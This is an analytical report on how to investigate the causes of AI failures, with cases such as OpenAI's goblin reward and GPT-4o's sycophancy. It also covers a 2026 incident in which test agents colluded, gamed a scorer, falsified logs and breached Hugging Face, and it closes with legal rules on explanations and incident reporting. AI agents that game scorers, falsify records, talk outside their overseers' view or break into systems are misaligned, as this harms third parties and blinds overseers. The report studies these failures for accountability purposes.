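To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI could take a copy of the model saved before the Nerdy training and train it in four ways.

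| | Creature words left in the reused examples | Creature words filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward kept | The original recipe | Shows the effect of the examples |
| Nerdy reward removed | Shows the effect of the reward | OpenAI's remedy |

OpenAI reports no such retraining. It removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if the goblins disappear from later models, nobody will know which change was responsible. That won't matter to users, but another developer trying to avoid the same problem would want to know whether to audit its rewards or its reuse of model-written examples.

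The evidence that the fix worked is weak. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. If former Nerdy users began seeing goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions should have fallen by about 66%. A drop of roughly that size would support the claim that mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, but it would not be evidence about the reward's role, because the model's training had not changed. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. This does not show that the fix failed, because GPT-5.5's training began before anyone found the cause.

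To curb GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, so any Codex user could measure its effect by running the same tasks with and without it and counting the mentions of creatures. Testing whether the corrected training works would require the first model trained entirely that way, and OpenAI's April 2026 account gives no figures for such a model.

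OpenAI also leaves open why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins. One reader wondered whether the model had picked up the word from a well-known blogger who had called GPT-5 his "Research Goblin". The reader withdrew the idea on learning that people had noticed the goblins in April 2025, months before the blog post. The investigators could narrow the question without any retraining by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in saved answers and scoring both versions. If the score fell, the reward depended on the word itself. If it stayed the same, the reward probably favoured the playful writing in which goblins tend to appear.

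### Three explanations from 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's fuller explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including newer data, better use of memory, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

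Restoring the old version was a good remedy whether or not this diagnosis was correct. Because it reversed every change at once, it could show that something in the update was responsible, but not which changes. The thumbs-up reward is a plausible cause, since people often like agreement. To test the claim that the changes were harmful only in combination, OpenAI would have had to train versions with some of the changes and not others.

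Before the full release, OpenAI had also run A/B tests of the update, which are randomised experiments that compare two versions on different groups of people. The small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. The A/B tests may well have measured approval correctly, but flattery raises approval, so this fault looked like an improvement.

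Users complained in August and early September 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's postmortem traced the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the models. The cause was not learned behaviour, so searching the training data would not have revealed it. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, could make the software overlook the most probable token.

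Investigators can run the same weights on the same prompt with a different server or an earlier version of the software. If the problem disappears, the model itself is not at fault. Anthropic's engineers still took weeks to find the three faults, because they overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. The engineers' usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake. Once the engineers had found the faults, they could trace each one step by step, as in ordinary software. This is rarely possible for something a network has learned.

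xAI attributed two incidents involving its chatbot Grok in 2025 to changes in the chatbot's instructions. In May, Grok repeatedly mentioned "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts and review changes to them. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code that supplies Grok's instructions, which had added lines telling it to match the tone of other users' posts and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The May remedy was aimed at unauthorised edits and did not prevent a code update from adding harmful instructions.

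xAI said that it had identified the July lines through ablations, experiments that remove one element at a time. This is the right kind of comparison, but xAI published no rates, so outsiders could not tell how much each line had contributed. The company also described the cause as independent of the underlying language model. Its experiments could not establish that, because the model's training may have been a cause as well. A different model might have stayed civil under the same instructions, and xAI would have had to try some to find out.

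### The Hugging Face breach

The largest investigation so far concerns a July 2026 incident in OpenAI's internal testing. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

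OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher had spent six days at OpenAI and reached their conclusions jointly.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver. METR and Redwood concluded that most agents were more interested in the automatic scorer than in solutions.

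Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Many tasks could not be solved using that flaw, so the agents looked for a way to fool the check and hoped that data at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

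METR and Redwood had a model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label each agent's motives, allowing several per agent.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
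| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely and considered the two motives hard to tell apart. An agent's stated reasoning may also leave out what drove it. Agents that joined at the busiest hour could already have read other agents' reasons for joining, so the sample is weak evidence of what started the attack.

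The two accounts differ less than their headlines suggest, because OpenAI also reports that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had the flag. The difference in emphasis still affects which remedy to choose. If the agents were after solutions, OpenAI should make solutions harder to reach. If they were trying to satisfy an imaginary check, OpenAI might have prevented much of the attack by telling them how it would score their work. It could try this in a sealed copy of the test by telling only one of two groups of agents how they will be scored.

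The reports also give different impressions of how ethically the agents behaved. OpenAI quotes several agents that declined to take part and concludes that some ethical boundaries remained active. METR and Redwood looked at the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% joined in. Many had written that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

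### How much of this is causal evidence

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents did not choose their tasks, so this is stronger evidence than logs usually provide. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. This may partly explain why unsolved tasks were discussed more, since an agent that can't finish keeps working and has more time to find the other agents.

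ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, but only 198 tasks (22%) went unsolved. Both figures could be right, because a model can sometimes obtain a flag without using the intended flaw, and OpenAI's scorer would have counted that as a success.

The evidence about training is weaker. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from a training run that contributed to the research model and found that probing of the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as the run went on. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a high reward. OpenAI says only that such rewards may have contributed to the later behaviour. This caution is appropriate because, like the goblin curves, these are trends within a single training history,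 and the company does not report retraining the model without the rewarded cheating.

OpenAI ran one experiment after the incident, repeating ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software from its commercial products, which the July agents had lacked. Preliminary results indicated that these additions could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI names the missing safeguards as another factor in the incident, and this experiment is the strongest evidence for that diagnosis in either report. However, OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together and doesn't report the number of runs or attempts. If half the original runs had involved an attempt, establishing a hundredfold drop would take about 600 new runs without any attempts.

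An experiment on isolated agents would also leave out their influence on one another. Once the message board existed, each agent's decision depended on what others had posted, so the 700 attackers are closer to a single event than to 700 independent observations. To learn how often such a swarm forms, OpenAI would have to rerun whole groups of agents many times, which would be expensive and require a very secure laboratory.

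Some of the causes were human. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI revised its account to trace the incident back to May, seven weeks before the breach. That month, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another board, and OpenAI acknowledges that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company says its present system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also says it improved the monitors used in its investigation using hindsight. If it tuned the present system the same way, the system's ability to catch this incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

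### Incomplete and altered records

METR and Redwood's findings depend on the records they could see, and at first these were incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later estimated that the transcripts it had selected covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

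OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. When the investigators repeated the check, they could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection. They estimate that this collection covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Other investigators could also use one nearly complete record to measure the gaps in another.

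Some of the transcripts were also partly false, because the agents expected the scorer to read them and so had developed ways to falsify the log. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked results. All the cases that METR and Redwood found were small trials, though they could not exclude subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This conflicts with METR and Redwood's finding unless those graders and monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they did not address the conflict.

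Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. This used about $400,000 of free computing credit. Sol overlooked data, invented differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. People could partly address this by labelling a random sample of transcripts by hand and measuring how often Sol agreed with their labels.

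METR took no payment apart from the credits. OpenAI chose the period, agreed the list of questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their editing decisions.

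### What an outside investigator needs

The agreement excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity and apparently could not run ablations. The objection is sound, but OpenAI's own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach. Deactivating a dangerous model is sensible, but it also prevents the best test of any explanation. OpenAI kept the weights, so somebody could still run them later under stricter security.

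According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that investigators conducting a full inquiry should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They also need complete transcripts or working copies of the environment, and interviews with staff. They could then examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address the cause. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months.

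Researchers who study incidents involving agents have proposed a broader checklist. They sort contributing factors into those in the system, such as dangerous training data; those in the context, such as hostile instructions planted in a web page; and cognitive ones, such as a misunderstood request. To tell which factors contributed, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. The researchers recommend that companies keep this material and make it available on request, even if the incident report contains less.

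For the coding company, whose assistant deleted a customer's tests on Tuesday, the list might look like this.

| What the company keeps | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact instructions, messages and files at the start of the run | Rerun the task with one sentence removed |
| Every action and every reply from a tool, in a log that the assistant cannot alter | Establish what happened without relying on the assistant's account |
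| The model version, sampling settings and random numbers | Replay the run, or change one factor and hold the chance element fixed |
| The server and software version that handled the request | Check for a fault like those that affected Claude |
| Copies of the model from before each stage of training, with the data and rewards | Retrain without a suspect reward |

An investigator with only the first two rows could describe Tuesday's run in detail. If the company still offered the same model, she could also estimate how much the sentence "make all tests pass" had contributed. She would need the last row to find out whether the assistant had learned the habit from a reward.

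Privacy limits how widely the company can share such records, because the files belong to its customer. It could instead let investigators work on its premises, as OpenAI did. Privacy rules can also slow a company's own engineers, as Anthropic's did in 2025 by restricting their access to conversations that users had not reported. A company has to start keeping the records before anything goes wrong, because nobody can later reconstruct with certainty the random numbers or the replies of a website that has since changed.

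## What law and regulators ask for

Whether the law requires the coding company to keep those records or explain the deleted tests depends on what happened and who is asking. Someone who fails an automated credit check may have a right to reasons, and a regulator may demand a report after a serious failure. Courts and regulators sometimes have to act even when nobody can explain the product involved.

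### Reasons for a decision

The main European ruling on explanations of automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that implied very good credit. It claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

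The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them. In one woman's case, a court in Vienna asked an expert what this information should include. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers.

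The Court of Justice held that the company must explain, briefly and clearly, the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the woman can understand which of her data the system used and can contest the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, because most people could not follow it. A complete mechanistic explanation would therefore also fail if the company handed it over without simplifying it. The Court added that a company must explain even a complicated system.

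The Court said that the Viennese judges could accept a counterfactual as sufficient, meaning an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. A lender can produce one without looking inside its system, by changing one fact in an application and running the system again. The Court was addressing credit profiling like the woman's, so the ruling does not make a counterfactual sufficient for every automated decision.

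Several counterfactuals can be true at once, however. Suppose a system approves applicants who score at least 50 and gives one applicant 44. Another €300 of monthly income would add 6 points, and a different postcode would add 8. The lender will probably prefer to cite income, although the applicant has better grounds to challenge the use of her postcode. She has some protection because she is also entitled to understand which of her data the system used.

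If the lender uses a language model, the same application may succeed in one run and fail in the next. An accurate explanation would then compare approval rates, such as 40 out of 100 runs at the applicant's current income and 90 out of 100 at a higher one. Asking the model for its reasons would be a poor substitute, because the Court requires an account of the procedure the company actually used.

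The Court also limited the trade-secret defence. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

### Decisions that a person makes with a machine's advice

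The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by "high-risk" systems, including those that score credit and sort job applications. The current wording of *Article 86*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so the woman in Vienna would still rely on the GDPR. It matters more when an employee makes the final decision, although the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

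Article 86 does not require anyone to explain how the system calculated its output. Its text does not mention counterfactuals, but a counterfactual would be a natural way to describe the system's role, such as "with a better rating, the loan officer would have approved you". That claim is partly about the officer, and the bank cannot rerun her decision with a different rating. It could test whether ratings generally affect approvals by giving officers similar files with randomly assigned ratings.

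The European consumer federation BEUC reads the right to explanation more broadly. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) argues that people should learn the system's purpose, the specific data it used, and how that data led to the outcome. A lender could supply most of this from its records and some experiments, but explaining how the data led to the outcome could also mean describing the system's internal steps, which nobody could do for a large language model.

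### When the European rules start

The EU postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The sections that define and regulate high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

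Article 86 and Article 73, the duty to report serious incidents, are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Read alone, they have applied since 2 August 2026. But both depend on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules don't apply yet. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank therefore give the later dates for the reporting duty. The same reasoning would delay Article 86 until December 2027, though this is an inference from the Act's structure. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt from both articles unless their design changes significantly.

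Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. The provision on fines for these developers took effect a year later, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### Reports of serious incidents

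Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report as soon as it has established that a causal link is reasonably likely, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

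After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Experiments on a copy should avoid this problem, which is another reason to save the exact version involved.

The European Commission (2025) proposed a counterfactual test of causation in draft guidance. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened had the system worked properly. Indirect causes count too, so a provider might have to report a misread scan that led a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The test concerns a single event, but the provider can estimate the answer by comparing how often the harm occurs with and without the malfunction. It doesn't need to know the mechanism.

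A strict counterfactual test might find that no single factor caused a harm if there were backup causes. In the email experiment with Kimi K2.5, for example, removing one reason for disclosure often changed little because the model could act on the others. The phrase "in its concrete form" helps if, without that factor, the harm would have happened in a different way or at a different time, but not if it would have been exactly the same.

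The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers causes in more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show how they meet the Act's duties. Signatories commit to reporting the chain of events behind a serious incident, along with a root cause analysis. The analysis covers the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. An investigator could give this causal account using the methods in the earlier sections, and the Code does not require an explanation of how the network computed the output.

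The deadlines allow time for experiments. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with updates every four weeks and a full report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European Parliament and Council state in the Omnibus that following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act.

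California and New York require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers large-scale harm, thefts of model weights that lead to injury or death, and models that injure people after escaping control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules.

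| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What the company must explain | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days | A causal link or its reasonable likelihood, followed by an investigation | December 2027 or August 2028, on the likely reading |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | The chain of events, and eventually the root cause | For companies that have signed it |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | January 2026 |
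| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Much the same as California | January 2027 |

A company could comply with the reporting rule in California's SB 53 without knowing or investigating the cause of an incident. This makes sense for an emergency notice, since officials need to hear about a dangerous model before anyone has finished testing what caused its behaviour. But SB 53 does not require the company to send a causal analysis later.

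The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, to order companies it supervises to explain their AI systems, give access to them, and keep the relevant data. The office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A company that gives incomplete or incorrect explanations during an inspection risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

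### Compensation without an explanation

An injured person usually cannot run experiments on the system that harmed her, a problem that the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses. The directive counts software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but she does not have to show that anyone was careless.

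Article 10 of the directive relaxes this burden. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product was defective and such a defect typically causes that kind of damage, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

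The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that what is being presumed is likely, but technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The directive's introduction gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and says the claimant need not explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

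### A claim over a wrong dose

Suppose a company launches an app in January 2027 that uses a language model to answer questions about medicines. In March it tells Maria to take twice the correct dose of her heart tablets. She follows the advice, faints and breaks her hip.

The hospital's records prove the damage. Maria gives the court her saved conversation, which makes her claim plausible, so the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. This could include the app's instructions, the model version, safety tests and complaints from other users. The judge can limit who sees trade secrets. Maria has no right to a full account of the network, and the company could not provide one.

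The documents show that an update in February removed a step that checked every dose against a medical database. A court-appointed expert runs Maria's question 200 times on each version of the app.

| Version | Runs with a dangerous dose |
|---|---|
| After the update | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Same version with the check restored | 2 of 200 (1%) |

If Maria's conversation was typical of these runs, the formula for single cases gives a probability of at least 92% (1 − 1/12) that the missing check made the difference. The lower rate rests on two runs, so sampling error matters. At the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, the rate is still about 2.9 times higher without the check, which gives a probability of at least 65%.

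This would probably satisfy a court that decides on the balance of probabilities. German courts normally require a judge to be practically certain. The presumption could decide the case there, because with it Maria has to show only that the defect and the causal link are likely. The presumption would help her even more if the company had deleted the March version and nobody could run the experiment.

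The company might answer that Maria had fainted on the correct dose before, or that she never took the extra tablets. It might also use the directive's defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the company still controlled the product. That defence looks weak because anyone could have discovered the dangerous advice by asking the app questions, even if nobody can find its cause in the network's weights.

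Maria probably has no right to an explanation under the GDPR, because the app advised her and made no decision about her rights. If the model's developer has signed the Code of Practice, it may have to give the AI Office a root cause analysis, but the Code does not require it to send Maria one.

The coding company's customer would be less protected than Maria. The directive compensates only individuals and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so a business whose tests disappeared would have to rely on its contract. A coding assistant is also not normally a high-risk system. The clearest legal demands for an explanation therefore don't apply to the coding case from the earlier sections, and the company's reasons to investigate would be mainly commercial.

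### Approving a drug whose mechanism is unknown

Under American law, a drug can be approved even if nobody knows how it works. Since 1962 the statute has required manufacturers to show "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, defined as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations. A 1997 amendment allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept one such investigation together with confirmatory evidence. The labelling rules require the manufacturer to summarise the drug's known mechanism or, if the mechanism is unknown, to say so.

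In exchange, the FDA requires drug trials to have a clear objective, a valid comparison with a control group, a way of assigning patients that reduces bias, and reliable measurements. Approval covers a particular use and dose, and a manufacturer needs permission before making a major change to the drug or its production. Under similar rules, an AI developer that replaced its model's weights every few months would need approval each time.

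Manufacturers also have to tell the FDA within 15 days about any serious and unexpected adverse event, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider considers the causal link between its system and the incident before reporting. The American rule produces more irrelevant reports, but a company cannot stay silent because it has failed to see a connection, and regulators can look for patterns that no single report would reveal.

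Sometimes no trial is possible, for example when a treatment corrects a mutation that only one child has. In late 2025, two FDA leaders, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, described a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such cases. It relies on evidence that the treatment acts on the known cause of the disease and that patients improve. The FDA accepts strong experimental evidence for treatments whose mechanism is unknown, and is prepared to give more weight to a known mechanism when such evidence can't be obtained.

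### Banks and models they cannot explain

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses. Supervisors expect banks to understand these models, which becomes difficult when a bank switches to a large neural network. Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues discuss this problem in *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors worldwide.

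Common techniques for explaining a model's output can be inaccurate or unstable, so requiring a bank to use one doesn't guarantee that the bank understands its model. One proposal is for supervisors to accept some loss of explainability when a complex model performs better, provided that the bank adds safeguards such as closer monitoring, better control of its data, human oversight and a way to shut the model off. For models that determine capital, supervisors could restrict their use or set an output floor.

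An output floor limits how much harm a wrong model can do. Under the international Basel rules, a bank that uses its own model must count at least

max(model's figure, 72.5% × standard figure)

as its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its required capital depends. If the standard method gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €55 million, the bank has to use €72.5 million. The supervisor does not need to know why the model's figure is so low. The equivalent for the coding assistant would be to make the test files read-only, so that no deletion could succeed whatever the model did.

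Such limits work best when someone can say in advance which outcomes are unacceptable. A supervisor can set a minimum for a number, but it is much harder to write a limit that covers all the advice a chatbot might give.

### Whether these rules discourage understanding

One objection is that these arrangements reward ignorance. A manufacturer that can get a drug approved on the basis of a clinical trial has less reason to study how the drug works, and a claimant who can win with a presumption has no reason to pay for an investigation. If AI regulators copied this approach, developers might stop trying to understand their models.

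The history of drugs only partly supports this worry. Companies study mechanisms because it helps them design the next product. The 1971 discovery of how aspirin works led to a new family of painkillers, including Vioxx. Its manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial showed it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Drug law had not prevented the research, and the newer drug still needed a trial.

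A legal presumption also puts pressure on the party best placed to investigate. The company in Maria's case can escape liability by showing that something else caused her fall, so it has a financial reason to keep records and run experiments. If it understands nothing about its product, it will struggle to rebut the presumption.

However, this incentive is flawed because a company might avoid tests that could produce damaging results before any lawsuit begins. A court can order the company to disclose evidence it holds and to organise that evidence into new documents, but the directive does not require it to run new experiments. Compulsory investigations, such as those under Article 73, address this problem better than liability alone.

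In all these cases, companies have more reason to find causes than mechanisms, since a tested causal account is usually enough to rebut a presumption or complete a root cause analysis. A law that required full interpretability today would in effect ban large language models, because no developer could comply. People who believe that safety ultimately depends on full interpretability will still find a causal account inadequate.

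European lawmakers ask for causes without setting a standard of proof. The FDA's regulations describe what makes a comparison valid, but the Code of Practice asks for a root cause analysis without requiring a control group, a minimum number of runs or a test of the remedy. A signatory could submit an account like OpenAI's explanation of the goblins, in which the company relied on correlations and changed two things at once, and the Code gives the AI Office no stated ground for sending it back.

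## Tests a causal account should pass before it is trusted

Without a legal standard of proof, a company has to decide for itself when its account of a root cause is good enough. Epidemiologists have argued about similar decisions for decades, because they often have to name a disease's cause when they cannot run an experiment and do not know the mechanism. In 2025 and 2026, language model researchers proposed some standards of their own.

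### Hill's nine viewpoints

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill asked when doctors may conclude that something in the workplace is making people ill. He thought the decisive question was whether changing the suspected hazard would change how often the illness occurs. He did not think doctors always had to wait to find out how the hazard does its damage, which he accepted might take much longer.

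Hill's best example is a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses. At national death rates, about one lung cancer death and a fraction of one nasal cancer death would have been expected. Deaths from other causes were close to normal, and all the extra cancers were among men who worked in the chemical processes. The refinery had made some changes in 1923, before anyone suspected a hazard, and no man who joined after that year developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave hazard.

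Hill recommended studying an association from nine viewpoints. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) compared these with newer methods of causal inference and found some viewpoints much more useful than others. Some also apply better than others to language models.

| Viewpoint | Question in epidemiology | Use for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the illness much more common among exposed people? | Mainly for logs, where confounders are a danger |
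| Consistency | Do different researchers and methods agree? | High, if the methods have different weaknesses |
| Specificity | Does the exposure lead to this illness and no other? | Low; a negative control is better |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Essential, and easy to check for a prompt |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more illness? | High, when the experimenter sets the dose |
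| Plausibility | Does the link fit what biologists know? | Low, because so little is known about the network |
| Coherence | Does the link conflict with known facts about the illness? | Low |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the illness? | Highest |
| Analogy | Has something similar had a similar effect? | As a source of hypotheses |

Hill gave weight to strong associations because only a powerful confounder could produce a very large ratio. In the London cholera epidemic of 1854, houses with sewage-polluted water had 14 times the death rate of houses with clean water. A large ratio matters less to a developer who can assign prompts at random, because randomization deals with confounders even when the effect is small.

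Shimonovich and colleagues warn that a confounder can easily produce a dose-response gradient. If overcrowding makes people both drink more and develop tuberculosis, tuberculosis will rise with drinking even if alcohol is harmless. An experimenter who sets the dose avoids this problem. In the Kimi K2 Thinking experiment, the researchers set the number of type errors themselves, so no outside factor could have driven both the errors and the workarounds.

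Hill gave some weight to specificity, the link between a cause and one particular effect, but he knew that many causes have several effects. Infected milk, for example, spread scarlet fever, typhoid and several other diseases. Shimonovich and colleagues prefer a negative control, such as an outcome that the suspected cause could not affect. Hill made a similar comparison in his early study of Lancashire cotton mills. Workers in the dusty cardroom had over three times as much respiratory illness as other workers but no more illness of other kinds, so the cardroom workers were probably not just less healthy in general.

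As a negative control, the coding company could check its logs to see whether customers submitted longer programs with prompts containing the word "urgent" than with prompts without it. The word can't have lengthened a program that the customer had already written, so if the lengths differed, the engineers would know that the two groups of tasks were not alike.

Consistent results are weaker evidence when every study shares the same flaw. Hill describes a study that asks patients awaiting surgery for a stomach ulcer about recent family crises, and compares them with patients awaiting a hernia operation. The ulcer patients may report more crises only because someone in the middle of a crisis can postpone a hernia operation but not surgery for a perforated ulcer. Repeating the study exactly would repeat the mistake. Hill therefore put more trust in similar results from different methods, as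 researchers in model forensics do.

He insisted that none of the nine viewpoints was essential, and that investigators should ask whether any other explanation was as likely as cause and effect. This leniency made sense in a field where experiments were rare, but it suits AI developers less well because they can usually run an experiment, and because a company investigating its own product might choose the viewpoints that favour it.

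### Claims that go further than the evidence

Joshi and colleagues, who applied Pearl's three levels to refusals, also checked how well researchers' wording matches their methods. They collected 186 claims about model internals from 50 papers and had Claude Opus 4.5 assign a level to each method and to the wording of each claim. In 53.5% of cases, the wording implied a higher level than the method could support. Typically, researchers changed one component, saw an effect, and wrote as if they had found the only mechanism.

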